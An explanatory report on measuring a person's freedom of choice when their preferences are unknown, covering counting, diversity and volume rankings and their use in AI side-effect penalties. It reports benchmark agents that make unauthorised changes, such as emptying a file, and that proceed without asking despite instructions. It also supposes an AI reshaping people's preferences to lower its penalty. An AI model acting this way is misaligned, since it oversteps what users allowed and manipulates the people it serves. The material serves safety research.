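# Measuring a person's freedom when their goals are unknown: opportunity sets, primary goods, capabilities and AI side-effect penalties

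## What is the problem of measuring freedom without knowing what a person wants?

Much of the work on freedom of choice in welfare economics (the part of economics that judges how well or badly off people are) and political philosophy concerns how to tell whether one person has more freedom than another, or more than she had last year, without first settling what she wants to do with it. The usual economic measures help little because they are based on what people end up with. In the past decade, designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have run into the same problem. They want a system to do its job without destroying the options of the people around it, but they cannot list in advance everything those people care about.

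The economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. In one world, it is the only occupation open to her. In another, she chooses it from a broad range of decent occupations. An evaluation that looks only at outcomes counts the two worlds as equal, because she ends up in the same job. Foster thinks the wider choice gives her more freedom.

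He separates this from complaints about how the choice came about, such as when a society bars Jill from most careers because she is a woman, or when an official chooses for her. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who has long argued for bringing freedom into welfare economics, calls how a choice comes about the process aspect of freedom, and what Jill has to choose from the opportunity aspect. This report covers measures of the opportunity aspect.

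### Options, sets and rankings

An *option* is one of the mutually exclusive things a person could choose or bring about. Her *opportunity set* is all the options open to her at a given moment. A *preference ordering* ranks every pair of options by how much she likes them, allowing ties. It must be consistent, so if she likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as walking, she likes the train at least as much as walking. A *freedom ranking* is a rule for judging whether one opportunity set offers at least as much freedom as another, and it may leave some pairs of sets unranked.

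How to get from a ranking of options to a ranking of sets depends on what happens to the sets afterwards. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of the economic literature, shows this with two options. To illustrate the point, suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus, and that this preference is the same in each of the following cases. If a coin decides how she travels, she would rather have the train alone than the pair, since the coin may pick the bus. If she decides for herself and cares only about how she travels, the pair is exactly as good as the train alone, because she takes the train in both cases. If she also values having a choice, or suspects that she may feel differently next month, the pair is better than the train alone. If the ranking is to reflect only freedom, there is a case for putting the pair first and ranking the train alone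 equal to the bus alone, because a person with one option has no choice, whatever the option is.

A set of options also omits the reasons other options are unavailable. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a man who cannot become a football player. The same careers remain open to him whether the state bars him because he is black or a physical handicap rules the career out, but the difference may well matter to his freedom.

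### Judging a set by its best option

Standard economics has a ready way of valuing an opportunity set, which is to look at the best thing in it. Economists call this the set's *indirect utility*. For two opportunity sets S and T, the rule is:

S is at least as good as T exactly when max(S) R max(T)

Here max(S) is the option in S that the person ranks highest, and R means "is at least as good as". Consumer theory values a budget this way, by the best basket of goods it can buy. Under this approach, options the person would not choose add no value in themselves.

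The indirect-utility rule requires a preference ordering, because max(S) is undefined without one. Barberà and colleagues report a result by the economist David Kreps about rankings in which, if S is at least as good as T, adding all of T to S leaves S exactly as good as before. (If three buses are at least as good as a train, for example, opening a station for someone who already has the buses does her no good.) Kreps proved that every complete and consistent ranking with this property is the indirect-utility ranking for some preference ordering. Anyone who ranks sets this way has therefore assumed an ordering, even if they never state it.

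Foster classifies approaches to measuring freedom by what the measurer knows about a person's preferences. The measurer may have no preference ordering, one, or several, any of which might turn out to be the person's own when they choose. Indirect utility applies when there is one ordering.

### The robot and the vase

AI designers meet the problem most plainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so going round the vase takes a little longer and earns nothing, and the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short an electrical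 socket, damage the walls, or do many other kinds of harm that nobody thought of. A reward for one aim gives no weight to anything the designer left out, so an agent may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task.

Agents built on language models now do this with files and calendars. In one example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. Over 150 such tasks, frontier agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did what the user asked 95% of the time, but did it without causing the tested harm only 37% of the time. These tasks are not representative of ordinary work, because the benchmark kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had finished the job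 and caused the harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as two messages with the same subject line. The models made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Without the tasks that had an ambiguous request, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%. Even this lower figure counts all unauthorised changes, some of which were presumably harmless.

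Both tests could catch the damage because each task came with a specification, either of the changes the user had permitted or of the particular harm to look for. A robot loose in a building has no such specification to go by. The general remedy that researchers have proposed is a *side-effect penalty*, a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for changes to its environment that its task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

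r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task and s is the state of the world that the agent has brought about. The state s′ is the *baseline*, the state with which the penalty compares s. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between them into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. A robot crossing a room gains very little by walking through a vase, so the penalty outweighs the gain and the robot goes round. A robot with an omelette to make gains a great deal by breaking eggs and cannot do without it, so there the reward wins.

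Either the baseline or the deviation measure can cause problems independently of the other. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the robot started work, but the world also changes on its own. In a toy sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the penalty is measured from the starting state, the robot does best to take the dish off the belt, because that state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the dish.

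Comparing with what would have happened had the robot done nothing solves that problem but creates another. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the robot's task is to rescue it. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the robot is still penalized for the intact vase after it has received its reward. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A more refined baseline is what would have happened had the robot skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to undo the rescue, but the designer then has to predict each action's delayed effects.

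Doing nothing is not always safe, either. An agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

A sound baseline helps measure freedom by separating the options that the robot closed from those that would have closed anyway, which a bare list of options cannot do in the football case. The deviation measure has to capture how bad each closure is, and the size of the change alone is a poor guide. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty favours the reaction that yields the least waste, even though that waste may be toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. A heavier penalty shuts the plant, and a lighter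 one leaves the risk of poison in place. They conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of value, and that how to specify it is an open problem.

Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, so a side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided. This means d has to express how much an affected person has lost. Richens and colleagues have proposed measuring harm by comparing how well off a person is when the AI system acts with how well off she is when it does not. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) discusses this proposal alongside the side-effect penalties. Judging how well off she is requires some view of what is good for her, and if that view comes from her preferences, the designer has returned to indirect utility. A designer who does not know her preferences needs a measure of lost freedom instead.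 That measure has to be a number because the formula above uses subtraction. A freedom ranking only puts sets in order, so the designer must also decide how far apart two sets are.

### Three buses and a train

The same example will serve for all the measures below. A resident can get to work by red bus, blue bus, green bus or train. A repair robot can do a job in the town in two ways, equally quick and equally cheap. One closes the station and leaves her with set A (the red, blue and green buses). The other blocks two of the buses and leaves her with set B (the red bus and the train). If the robot had done nothing, she would have kept all four options, so the baseline is not in dispute and the answer depends only on how deviation from it is measured. The robot does not know what the resident prefers. Which action takes more freedom from her?

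Set A has more options, but set B includes a train. The vehicles come from the theory of choice, where Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) use a yellow bus, a red bus and a train to illustrate a weakness in a model of how people choose at random. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that the model goes wrong when two of the options are very similar.

Indirect utility would let the robot compare A and B for any particular resident. If buses make her sick, the train is her best option, and closing the station was the worse action. If she wants above all to ride with a friend who takes the blue bus, she is better off with A. If she has always taken the red bus and always will, A and B are worth the same to her and neither action harmed her. The result depends on the resident, and the robot cannot tell which resident it is dealing with.

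The robot could try to find out what people want, and often it should. But *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives three reasons for not relying on people's actual goals: preferences change, observation cannot pin them down, and any prediction of them is uncertain. It instead measures a person's power over the goals she might conceivably have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise starts from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. AI agents also don't always ask when they should. The eleven models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were explicitly instructed to ask the user a short question when a request was ambiguous, yet they went ahead without asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. And a closed station affects thousands of people whom the robot will never meet. A good guess about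 what people want is enough in easy cases, since hardly anyone wants a file emptied without their knowledge, but it helps least where people differ, as they do about trains.

Economists and philosophers have developed three kinds of measure that don't require knowing the resident's preferences. The first compares sets of options by how many options they contain, how different those options are, or how well they would serve the various preferences she might have. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible axioms together imply ranking sets only by the number of options. The second, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, measures how much she has of the things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities and income. The third, due to Amartya Sen, considers what she is actually able to do and be, such as whether she can get to work using the options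 the robot has left her, given her mobility, her money and the steps up to the platform.

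## If nothing is known about preferences, must we just count options?

The resident loses options whichever way the robot does its job, and we can tell this without knowing her preferences. She starts with four options, and that set contains both A and B. *Set inclusion* ranks S as offering at least as much freedom as T exactly when every option in T is also in S. Foster calls this the most basic freedom ranking available without information about preferences.

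Set inclusion leaves many pairs of sets unranked. A has no train and B has no blue or green bus, so neither contains the other, and the robot cannot rank them. Four options form 15 non-empty sets and so 105 pairs, of which set inclusion ranks only 50. It never ranks two different sets of the same size.

Barberà and colleagues do not object to the rule's claim that S offers at least as much freedom as T if it contains T, but they call the claim that S does so *only* if it contains T extremely strong. They report a theorem of Sen's that depends on this second claim. Sen took a shopper's budget as her opportunity set and proved that, once a competitive market has settled, nobody can gain freedom without somebody else losing some. The rule makes this apparent defence of markets easier to prove, because it counts so few changes as gains. The economist Yongsheng Xu showed by an example that the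 proof may fail under a ranking that compares more sets.

A side-effect penalty needs a number for each of the robot's two actions. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed one. Start with a finite list of actions, count the n that the person is free to do and the m that she is not, and take

n / (n + m)

as the measure of her freedom. If the list holds the four ways of getting to work, the resident scores 1 before the robot arrives, 3/4 with A and 2/4 with B. For any fixed list, the ratio puts sets in the same order as simply counting the options in them. But the size of a loss depends on the list. Add a ferry that nobody in the town has ever been able to take, and closing the station costs the resident 1/5 instead of 1/4, although nothing in the town has changed. Somebody also has to write the list, and a designer who could list everything that mattered would have had much less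 of a problem in the first place.

### Three axioms

Steiner proposed a measure and defended it against objections. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, instead stated conditions that a freedom ranking ought to meet and then worked out which rankings meet them. Below, S ≽ T means that S offers at least as much freedom as T, S ≻ T means that S offers more, and S ~ T means that they offer the same amount.

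*Indifference between no-choice situations:* for any options x and y,

{x} ~ {y}

Any two single options thus tie, as the traveller's train alone and bus alone do. The economists Jones and Sugden proposed this condition in 1982 and called it the "principle of no choice". Pattanaik and Xu later arrived at it independently.

*Simple expansion monotonicity:* for any two different options x and y,

{x, y} ≻ {x}

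A person with two options has some choice, which is more than none.

*Strong independence:* for any option z that is in neither S nor T,

S ≽ T exactly when S ∪ {z} ≽ T ∪ {z}

Here S ∪ {z} is the set S with z added. If the resident is at least as free with S as with T, this remains true when a bicycle is added to both sets or removed from both.

The theorem also assumes that the ranking is transitive (if S ≽ T and T ≽ U, then S ≽ U). It does not assume that the ranking can compare every pair of sets. Pattanaik and Xu proved that exactly one ranking meets all these conditions, and it is the counting rule:

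S ≽ T exactly when |S| ≥ |T|

where |S| is the number of options in S.

### The proof, with buses

It is easy to check that the counting rule satisfies the three axioms. The harder part is showing that no other ranking does, which takes two stages. The first stage shows that the axioms require sets of equal size to tie.

Single options tie by the no-choice axiom. For sets of two, compare {red, blue} with {red, train}. Set the red bus aside, and what remains is {blue} and {train}, which tie. Put the red bus back into both, and by independence they still tie:

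{blue} ~ {train}, so {red, blue} ~ {red, train}

Suppose instead that the two pairs share no option, as with {red, blue} and {green, train}. With nothing to set aside, the proof uses a third set that overlaps both. {red, blue} ties with {red, green} because they share the red bus, and {red, green} ties with {green, train} because they share the green one. By transitivity, {red, blue} ties with {green, train}.

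The result for sets of three follows from the result for sets of two. Removing the red bus from {red, blue, green} and {red, blue, train} leaves {blue, green} and {blue, train}, which tie, as already shown. Adding the red bus back to both sets preserves the tie.

The general step works the same way. Suppose that all sets of n options tie, and take two sets S and T with n + 1 options each. If they share an option, removing it leaves two sets of n options, which tie, and adding it back preserves the tie. If they share nothing, let U be T with one of its options replaced by one from S. U shares an option with S and n options with T, so it ties with both, and S therefore ties with T. Since all sets of one option tie, it follows by induction that any two sets of the same size tie.

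The second stage shows that a larger set offers more freedom than a smaller one. Compare A, the three buses, with B, the red bus and the train. Expansion gives {red, green} ≻ {red}. Add the blue bus to both sides:

{red, blue, green} ≻ {red, blue}

Independence applies in both directions, so if the larger sets tied, the smaller ones would have to tie too. The strict ranking therefore still holds after the addition. We showed in the first stage that {red, blue} ~ {red, train}, and combining this with the strict ranking gives A ≻ B. If the gap in size is bigger, we repeat the step for each extra option.

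Two of the axioms mention only sets of one or two options. Foster shows that, combined with independence, they imply that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, whatever options they contain. They also imply that adding any option to any set increases freedom, however bad the option is.

### What each axiom contributes

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, and the remaining alternatives depend a good deal on which one.

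Weakening the expansion axiom changes little, because the axiom does little more than exclude two odd alternatives to counting. Foster replaces it with the milder condition that adding a second option never *reduces* freedom. This allows only the counting rule and a trivial ranking under which all sets offer equal freedom. Dropping the axiom altogether, while still requiring that the ranking can compare single options with pairs, adds only reverse counting, under which fewer options mean more freedom.

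Independence is more open to dispute. Foster thinks it fundamental that adding the same option to two sets should not reverse their order, but he objects to the other half of the axiom, that removing an option from both should preserve their order. Suppose one person can get to work only by a slow bus, another can take that bus or an even slower one, and we count the second person as slightly freer. Then a fast line opens to both, and anyone would prefer it to either bus. We could reasonably say that the two people are now equally free. Strong independence rules this out, because if they are equally free with the fast line, they must have been equally free without it.

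If we keep only the half of independence that Foster accepts, along with the no-choice axiom and the milder form of expansion, the only rules left are counting rules with a cap. Each extra option adds freedom until there are k options, and further options add none. A and B tie if the cap is two, A ranks higher if it is three or more, and no cap ranks B higher.

Dropping independence entirely allows many more rankings. Any pair still beats any single option, but nothing fixes how pairs compare with one another or with larger sets, so a ranking can put the red bus and the train above the three buses. Other conditions can still imply the counting rule, however. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, replaces independence with the condition that adding x or y to the same set yields equal freedom if x and y are equally unlike what is already there. If every option is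 equally unlike every other, we can then swap the options in a set one at a time without changing its freedom. In that case, the condition implies the counting rule when combined with the no-choice axiom and a stronger form of expansion that covers sets of every size.

That leaves the no-choice axiom, which Foster identifies as the key to the result. Set inclusion satisfies the other two axioms but fails this one, because it doesn't rank single options against each other. Weighted counting also satisfies the other two. If the train has a weight of 3 and each bus a weight of 1, A scores 3 and B scores 4. Foster suggests weights as a natural generalisation of the theorem, though he does not prove it. But the weights express how much each option matters, and someone who knows nothing about that has no way to choose them.

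Another limitation of counting is that it works only for a finite number of options, while a shopper's budget allows infinitely many baskets of goods. For such cases Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a new set of conditions, and Barberà and colleagues point out that ranking sets by their volume satisfies them. But volume works poorly for thin sets. If someone can buy any amount of rice up to ten kilos and nothing else, their options form a line in a space with many dimensions. A line has zero volume, as does a single basket.

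### Hopping home

Sen became Pattanaik and Xu's best-known critic. In his example, he wants to walk the short distance home from his office. He compares being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. Each case leaves him one option, so under the no-choice axiom he is equally free in both. Sen thinks this is absurd because he would choose to walk if he could. He holds that we cannot judge what he calls effective freedom without looking at preferences.

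The same case counts against the expansion axiom. If the man who may walk home is also allowed to hop, the axiom implies that he has gained freedom, even though he would never use the new option.

Independence looks untouched, since the example never adds a common option to two sets. But it goes too, or at least the half of it that Foster doubts. Suppose, with Sen, that permission to hop adds nothing for someone who can walk:

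{walk, hop} ~ {walk}

Adding crawling to both sides of {walk, hop} ~ {walk} gives {walk, hop, crawl} ~ {walk, crawl}. Taking walking away from both sides then gives {hop, crawl} ~ {crawl}. So permission to hop would add nothing even for someone who could otherwise only crawl, which can't be what Sen means. Anyone who agrees with him about hopping therefore has a reason to reject something in all three axioms.

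Sen's argument may still matter when we don't know a person's preferences. It appeals to his own preferences, and the robot doesn't know the resident's, but we don't need to know anything about Sen in particular to guess that he would rather walk. Foster similarly argues that if we know which options a person prefers, defenders of the no-choice axiom must explain why a measure of freedom should ignore that information.

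### The amount of freedom and its value

Defenders of counting can reply that Sen is asking how much a person's freedom is worth to her, not how much freedom she has. Van Hees holds that preferences matter to the value of freedom, but that we can say what freedom consists in without mentioning them. Barberà and colleagues credit him with the distinction and also cite the political theorists Ian Carter and Felix Oppenheim. On this view, the man who may only hop and the man who may only walk have equal amounts of freedom, but the second man's freedom is worth far more. Permission to hop does give more freedom to someone who can walk, but the extra freedom is worthless. Ryan (2012) makes the same division in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field, placing the counting theorem under the extent of freedom and indirect utility under its instrumental value.

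People's preferences can adapt to what they have lost, which is a good reason not to let preferences settle how free someone is. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all medical education, and Bob eventually comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom by whether he can have what he likes best, he lost some when the ban came in and regained it when he changed his mind. Most political philosophers would say that he is still less free than he was. Counting options gives the same answer, because the ban removed an option and Bob's change of mind did not restore it. (Costella thinks that a ranking can still use Bob's preferences without this problem, if it uses them to work out which options let him express what he cares about.) An AI system penalized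 only for frustrating people's current preferences could reduce the penalty by getting them used to what it had taken away.

Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, draws a different distinction, between freedom and freedom of choice, and argues that it solves the problems raised by Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice. The man who may only walk home is free to walk, although he has no choice about how to get there. This distinction explains some of the appeal of the no-choice axiom. It is very plausible that people with a single option all have the same amount of choice, namely none, but much less obvious that they are all equally free.

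Non-philosophers also seem to distinguish how much freedom a set of options offers from how good the set is to have. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. found that a large majority of participants ranked sets by size when asked about freedom, while the participants' rules for ranking sets by welfare varied considerably.

Distinguishing the amount of freedom from its value makes counting options coherent, but perhaps not suitable for a side-effect penalty. The penalty is meant to be a proxy for harm to the people affected. If the amount of freedom can go up while its value stays the same, a robot could take away the one option that mattered, leave several worthless ones in place, and incur only a small penalty. A designer who adopts counting has to believe that amount and value mostly rise and fall together, and in Sen's example they don't.

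### The verdict on the two repairs

Under the counting rule, A ranks above B because it has three options and B has two. Suppose the robot's penalty is the number of options it removes. The penalty is then 1 for closing the station and 2 for blocking two buses. Since the two repairs are equally quick and cheap, the robot closes the station even if the penalty has only a tiny weight.

Most people would say it made the wrong choice. With B, residents who are content with any bus still have one, and residents who get sick on buses can take the train. A is better only for people who care about the blue or the green bus in particular, like the woman whose friend rides the blue one, and there can't be many of them.

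The proof begins with {blue} ~ {train}, which is at least defensible, since neither set offers any choice. It then adds the red bus to both and concludes that {red, blue} ~ {red, train}. The verdict goes wrong at this step, because a red bus adds much less for someone who already has a blue one than for someone who has only the train. Pattanaik and Xu saw this problem. According to van Hees, they took their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, because a rule this naive (their word, in the paper's summary) had to mean that something was wrong with the axioms. They suspected independence, which takes no account of how alike the options are, while Sen blamed the no-choice axiom. The distinction between amount and value answers Sen, but it doesn't answer the bus objection, which is that two buses offer less choice than a bus and a train.

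Foster reads the theorem as an account of what is left when the measurer has almost no information. If options are just labels that we cannot tell apart, he thinks the complaint that counting ignores their quality has little force. It may even be hard to do better than counting, since some ways of averaging over every preference a person might have also produce a count. But a measurer can know about the options without knowing the person's preferences, and the no-choice axiom treats the measurer as ignorant of both. The repair robot does not know whether the resident likes trains, but its map of the town shows that three of her four options are buses.

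## What counts as one option, and should similar options count for less?

The robot's map shows four ways to work because its maker listed each bus line separately. Another mapmaker might have treated the buses as a single service and shown two ways to work, bus and train. B would then have more options than A, by 2 to 1, whereas on the first map A had more, by 3 to 2, although nothing in the town has changed. A third mapmaker might list the bus lines separately and also count each of the train's eight carriages as an option, which would give B nine options and A three.

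*Individuation of options* is the decision about what counts as one option and what counts as two. The counting theorem doesn't help with it, because it starts from a list that somebody has already drawn up. Anyone can lengthen the list by describing an option more finely, and a finer description doesn't lengthen every set equally. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle. Counting puts the first person far ahead, though the second arguably has more choice. (Designers of AI systems make the same kind of decision when they choose which situations a system's model treats as one state.)

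Most economists who have worked on the problem accept the list as it stands and give similar options less weight. They use *diversity* to mean how much the options in a set differ, rather than how many there are.

### Grouping similar options

The simplest method needs only a yes-or-no judgement of whether any two options are similar. *On diversity and freedom of choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) uses these judgements to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. It divides each set into as few groups as possible, so that any two options in the same group are similar, and ranks sets with more groups higher.

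If the three buses are all similar to one another and none is similar to the train, A forms one group and B forms two, so the rule ranks them as most people would. It satisfies the no-choice axiom but violates strong independence, because adding the red bus to {blue} leaves one group, while adding it to {train} makes two. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* that the other axioms require that an option similar to everything in a set of similar options adds nothing to it, that a dissimilar one adds something, and that the ranking behaves consistently when sets merge.

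Similar options do not always fall into neat groups. A tram stops in the street like a bus and runs on rails like a train. If a tram counts as similar to both, a resident who already has a bus and a train gains nothing from a new tram line, because two groups still cover all three options.

The grouping rule also depends on how alike two options must be to count as similar. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), a study of measures used in machine learning, examines a closely related measure, the largest number of items that are all more than a distance *t* apart. If *t* is too high, every set scores 1, and if it is too low, the measure just counts distinct items. The same problem arises in the repair robot example. Under a strict standard of similarity, the red and blue buses are different options, so A scores 3 and B scores 2. Under a loose one, buses and trains are both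 public transport, so A and B each score 1.

Even with a sensible standard, classifying options only as similar or dissimilar is coarse. Van Hees points out that a red bus has far more in common with a blue train than with a glass of red wine. If all three count as dissimilar from one another, the train and the bus are counted as offering as much freedom as the train and the wine.

A side-effect penalty based on groups has a more practical defect. The resident's original four options form two groups, and so does B, so the robot receives no penalty for blocking two buses. In a town with forty bus lines, it could block thirty-nine without penalty. The resident would then depend on a single line, and the penalty would apply only if that one stopped too.

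### How far apart the options lie

Another approach treats options as points in a space and looks at how widely they spread. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting options with a rule that says a set offers more freedom when its range is larger, and proposed a way to settle conflicts between the two. The range is the *convex hull* of the points, which for points on a page is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them.

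Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, characterise a related rule that needs only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar, not numerical distances. They doubt that we can measure dissimilarity more precisely than this in many cases. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but probably not that the difference is exactly twice as large. The rule, called maxi-max, compares only the two most dissimilar options in each set. It also ranks B higher, because a bus and a train differ more than two buses do.

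Bervoets and Gravel's rule compares sets of options by their most dissimilar pair. In their example of four ways to travel between cities, going on foot and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, so the rule ranks {foot, train} equal to {foot, train, bike, car}. They find this counterintuitive. The result comes from one of their three axioms. Under this axiom, if A is more diverse than any two of B, C and D together, it must also be more diverse than all three together. Several moderate differences can therefore never add up to more than one large one. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, but a set whose most dissimilar pair is more dissimilar would still always rank higher.

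Van Hees objects to measures of range with an example about free speech, in which opinions lie on a scale from left to right. One country permits only the two extremes, and another also permits many positions in between. Both have the same range, so a range rule gives them equal freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that the extremes mainly determine this kind of freedom. But a country that permits every opinion except those at the far right has a smaller range than one that permits only the extremes. A range rule therefore gives it less freedom of speech, which is very hard to accept.

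### Adding up distances

To give credit for options in the middle as well as those at the edge, a measure has to add differences up without counting the same difference several times. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed one in 1992. Bossert and colleagues describe a step-by-step procedure that they report to be equivalent:

1. Find the option that lies closest to another option in the set. If several tie, take the one whose next-closest neighbour is nearer, and so on.
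2. Write down the distance to its closest neighbour and remove the option.
3. Repeat until one option is left, and add up the distances.

Suppose that any two buses are 1 apart and that each bus is 4 from the train. In A, we remove two buses one at a time and count a distance of 1 for each, which gives 2. B has only the distance between a bus and the train, so it scores 4. The original four options score 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Closing the station lowers the resident's score by 4, and blocking two buses lowers it by 2. The duplicates now have some value, but less than the train.

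Unlike maxi-max, this measure depends on the sizes of the distances, not just their order. If the train were only 1.5 from a bus, A would score 2 and B 1.5, so A would beat B. To prefer B, the designer has to claim that a train is more than twice as far from a bus as one bus is from another. Bervoets and Gravel think biologists could not make that kind of claim about chimpanzees and bees. Describing the options more finely can also still change the result. Six bus lines, each 1 from the others, score 5 and beat a bus and a train.

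Bossert and colleagues use the total only to rank sets. A robot that subtracts one total from another, as I did above to get 4 and 2, also relies on the size of the difference being meaningful.

### Valuing attributes

The economists Nehring and Puppe do without distances. In their 2002 theory, as Bervoets and Gravel describe it, the diversity of a set is the sum of the values of the attributes that its options have:

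diversity of S = the sum of λ(a) over every attribute a that at least one option in S has

where λ(a) is the value of attribute a. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. To apply this to the town, let running on roads be worth 4, running on rails 4, and each bus colour 1. A has roads and three colours, for a total of 7. B has roads, rails and one colour, for a total of 9. All four options together score 11.

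The table compares these results with the others. The rows for widest distance and summed distances use the same distances, although maxi-max needs only their order.

| Measure | A: three buses | B: red bus and train | All four | Loss from closing the station | Loss from blocking two buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Groups of similar options | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
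| Widest distance | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Summed distances | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted attributes | 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Under every measure except counting, the robot should keep the station open, but only the last two also penalize it for the buses. Weighted attributes also deal best with the mapmakers' choices, because splitting the train into eight carriages adds nothing to B unless the designer has given some value to sitting in a particular carriage. Somebody must still choose the attributes and their values. But the designer has to make that decision openly, and can argue about whether colour deserves any weight, while in a bare count the same decision is hidden in how the map was drawn.

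### Sets with infinitely many options

When there are infinitely many options, as in a shopper's budget, volume (or length or area, in fewer dimensions) can replace the count. Xu's *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (2004) showed that three axioms, including one about changes of scale, single out volume as the measure for ordinary budgets. Savaglio and Vannucci's *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments* (2006) characterised the volume ranking for a much wider class of shapes, including irregular budgets.

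Weighing rice in pounds instead of kilos multiplies the volume of every budget by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But other changes in how options are described can reverse the ranking. Suppose two people are making a 12-kilometre journey. One can travel at any speed from 6 to 12 kilometres an hour, and the other at any speed from 20 to 30. Measured by speed, the second person has the wider choice, with a range of 10 against 6. Measured by travel time, the first person does, because they can take anywhere from 60 to 120 minutes, a range of 60, while the second can take from 24 to 36 minutes, a range of 12. Both descriptions are accurate, and volume gives no reason to prefer either.

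Measures based on distance are even more fragile, because changing the units can reverse the answer. Suppose two buses take equally long but differ in fare by £3, while a third bus and a train cost the same but differ by 20 minutes. If the robot measures time in minutes, the second pair is further apart, because 20 is more than 3, but if it measures time in hours, the first pair is further apart, because 20 minutes becomes a third.

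Measuring freedom by volume also assumes a view about what matters. One of Xu's axioms, symmetry, means that swapping the axes leaves a set's rank unchanged. Fayard and colleagues object that people often care more about one dimension than another. They also show that volume can miss a real gain. If each option is scored for speed and comfort, a set's volume is the area of the region containing every pair of scores that some option in the set equals or beats. An option scoring (1, 1) covers a square of area 1. Adding a faster but thoroughly uncomfortable option scoring (2, 0) extends the region only by a line, which has no area, so the person's measured freedom stays the same even though she can now travel faster.

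### Van Hees's impossibility results

These measures replace counting, but van Hees asked whether its axioms could be repaired instead. He kept the no-choice axiom and made independence depend on how far the added option is from each set. If two sets offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the set further from that option should then offer more freedom. If one set already offers more freedom, it should still do so after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

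This requires a distance between an option and a whole set, for which the usual choice is the distance to the set's nearest member. Van Hees mentions holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, and they are enough to produce a contradiction. By the no-choice axiom, {1 week} ties with {4 weeks}. Add the three-week holiday to both. It lies two weeks from the first and one from the second, so

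{1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}

Now add the two-week holiday. It lies one week from the nearest member of each set, so the first set stays ahead:

{1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}

If we add the two-week holiday first, the same reasoning gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Each set would have to offer more freedom than the other, so no ranking can satisfy both axioms.

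Van Hees criticizes the nearest-member distance for discarding information about the other members. But using the furthest member also leads to a contradiction with four evenly spaced options, and a weighted mixture of the two distances leads to one with five, given a slightly stronger axiom.

Adding up the distances to every member gives a consistent ranking, but a strange one. Suppose someone can already take a one-week or a three-week holiday. A two-week holiday is one week from each, a total of 2 weeks. A six-day holiday is one day from the first and fifteen days from the second, a total of nearly 2.3 weeks. By this measure, the six-day holiday adds more freedom than the two-week one, though it is almost a copy of the one-week holiday. When van Hees added an axiom to stop near-copies from doing this, the contradictions returned.

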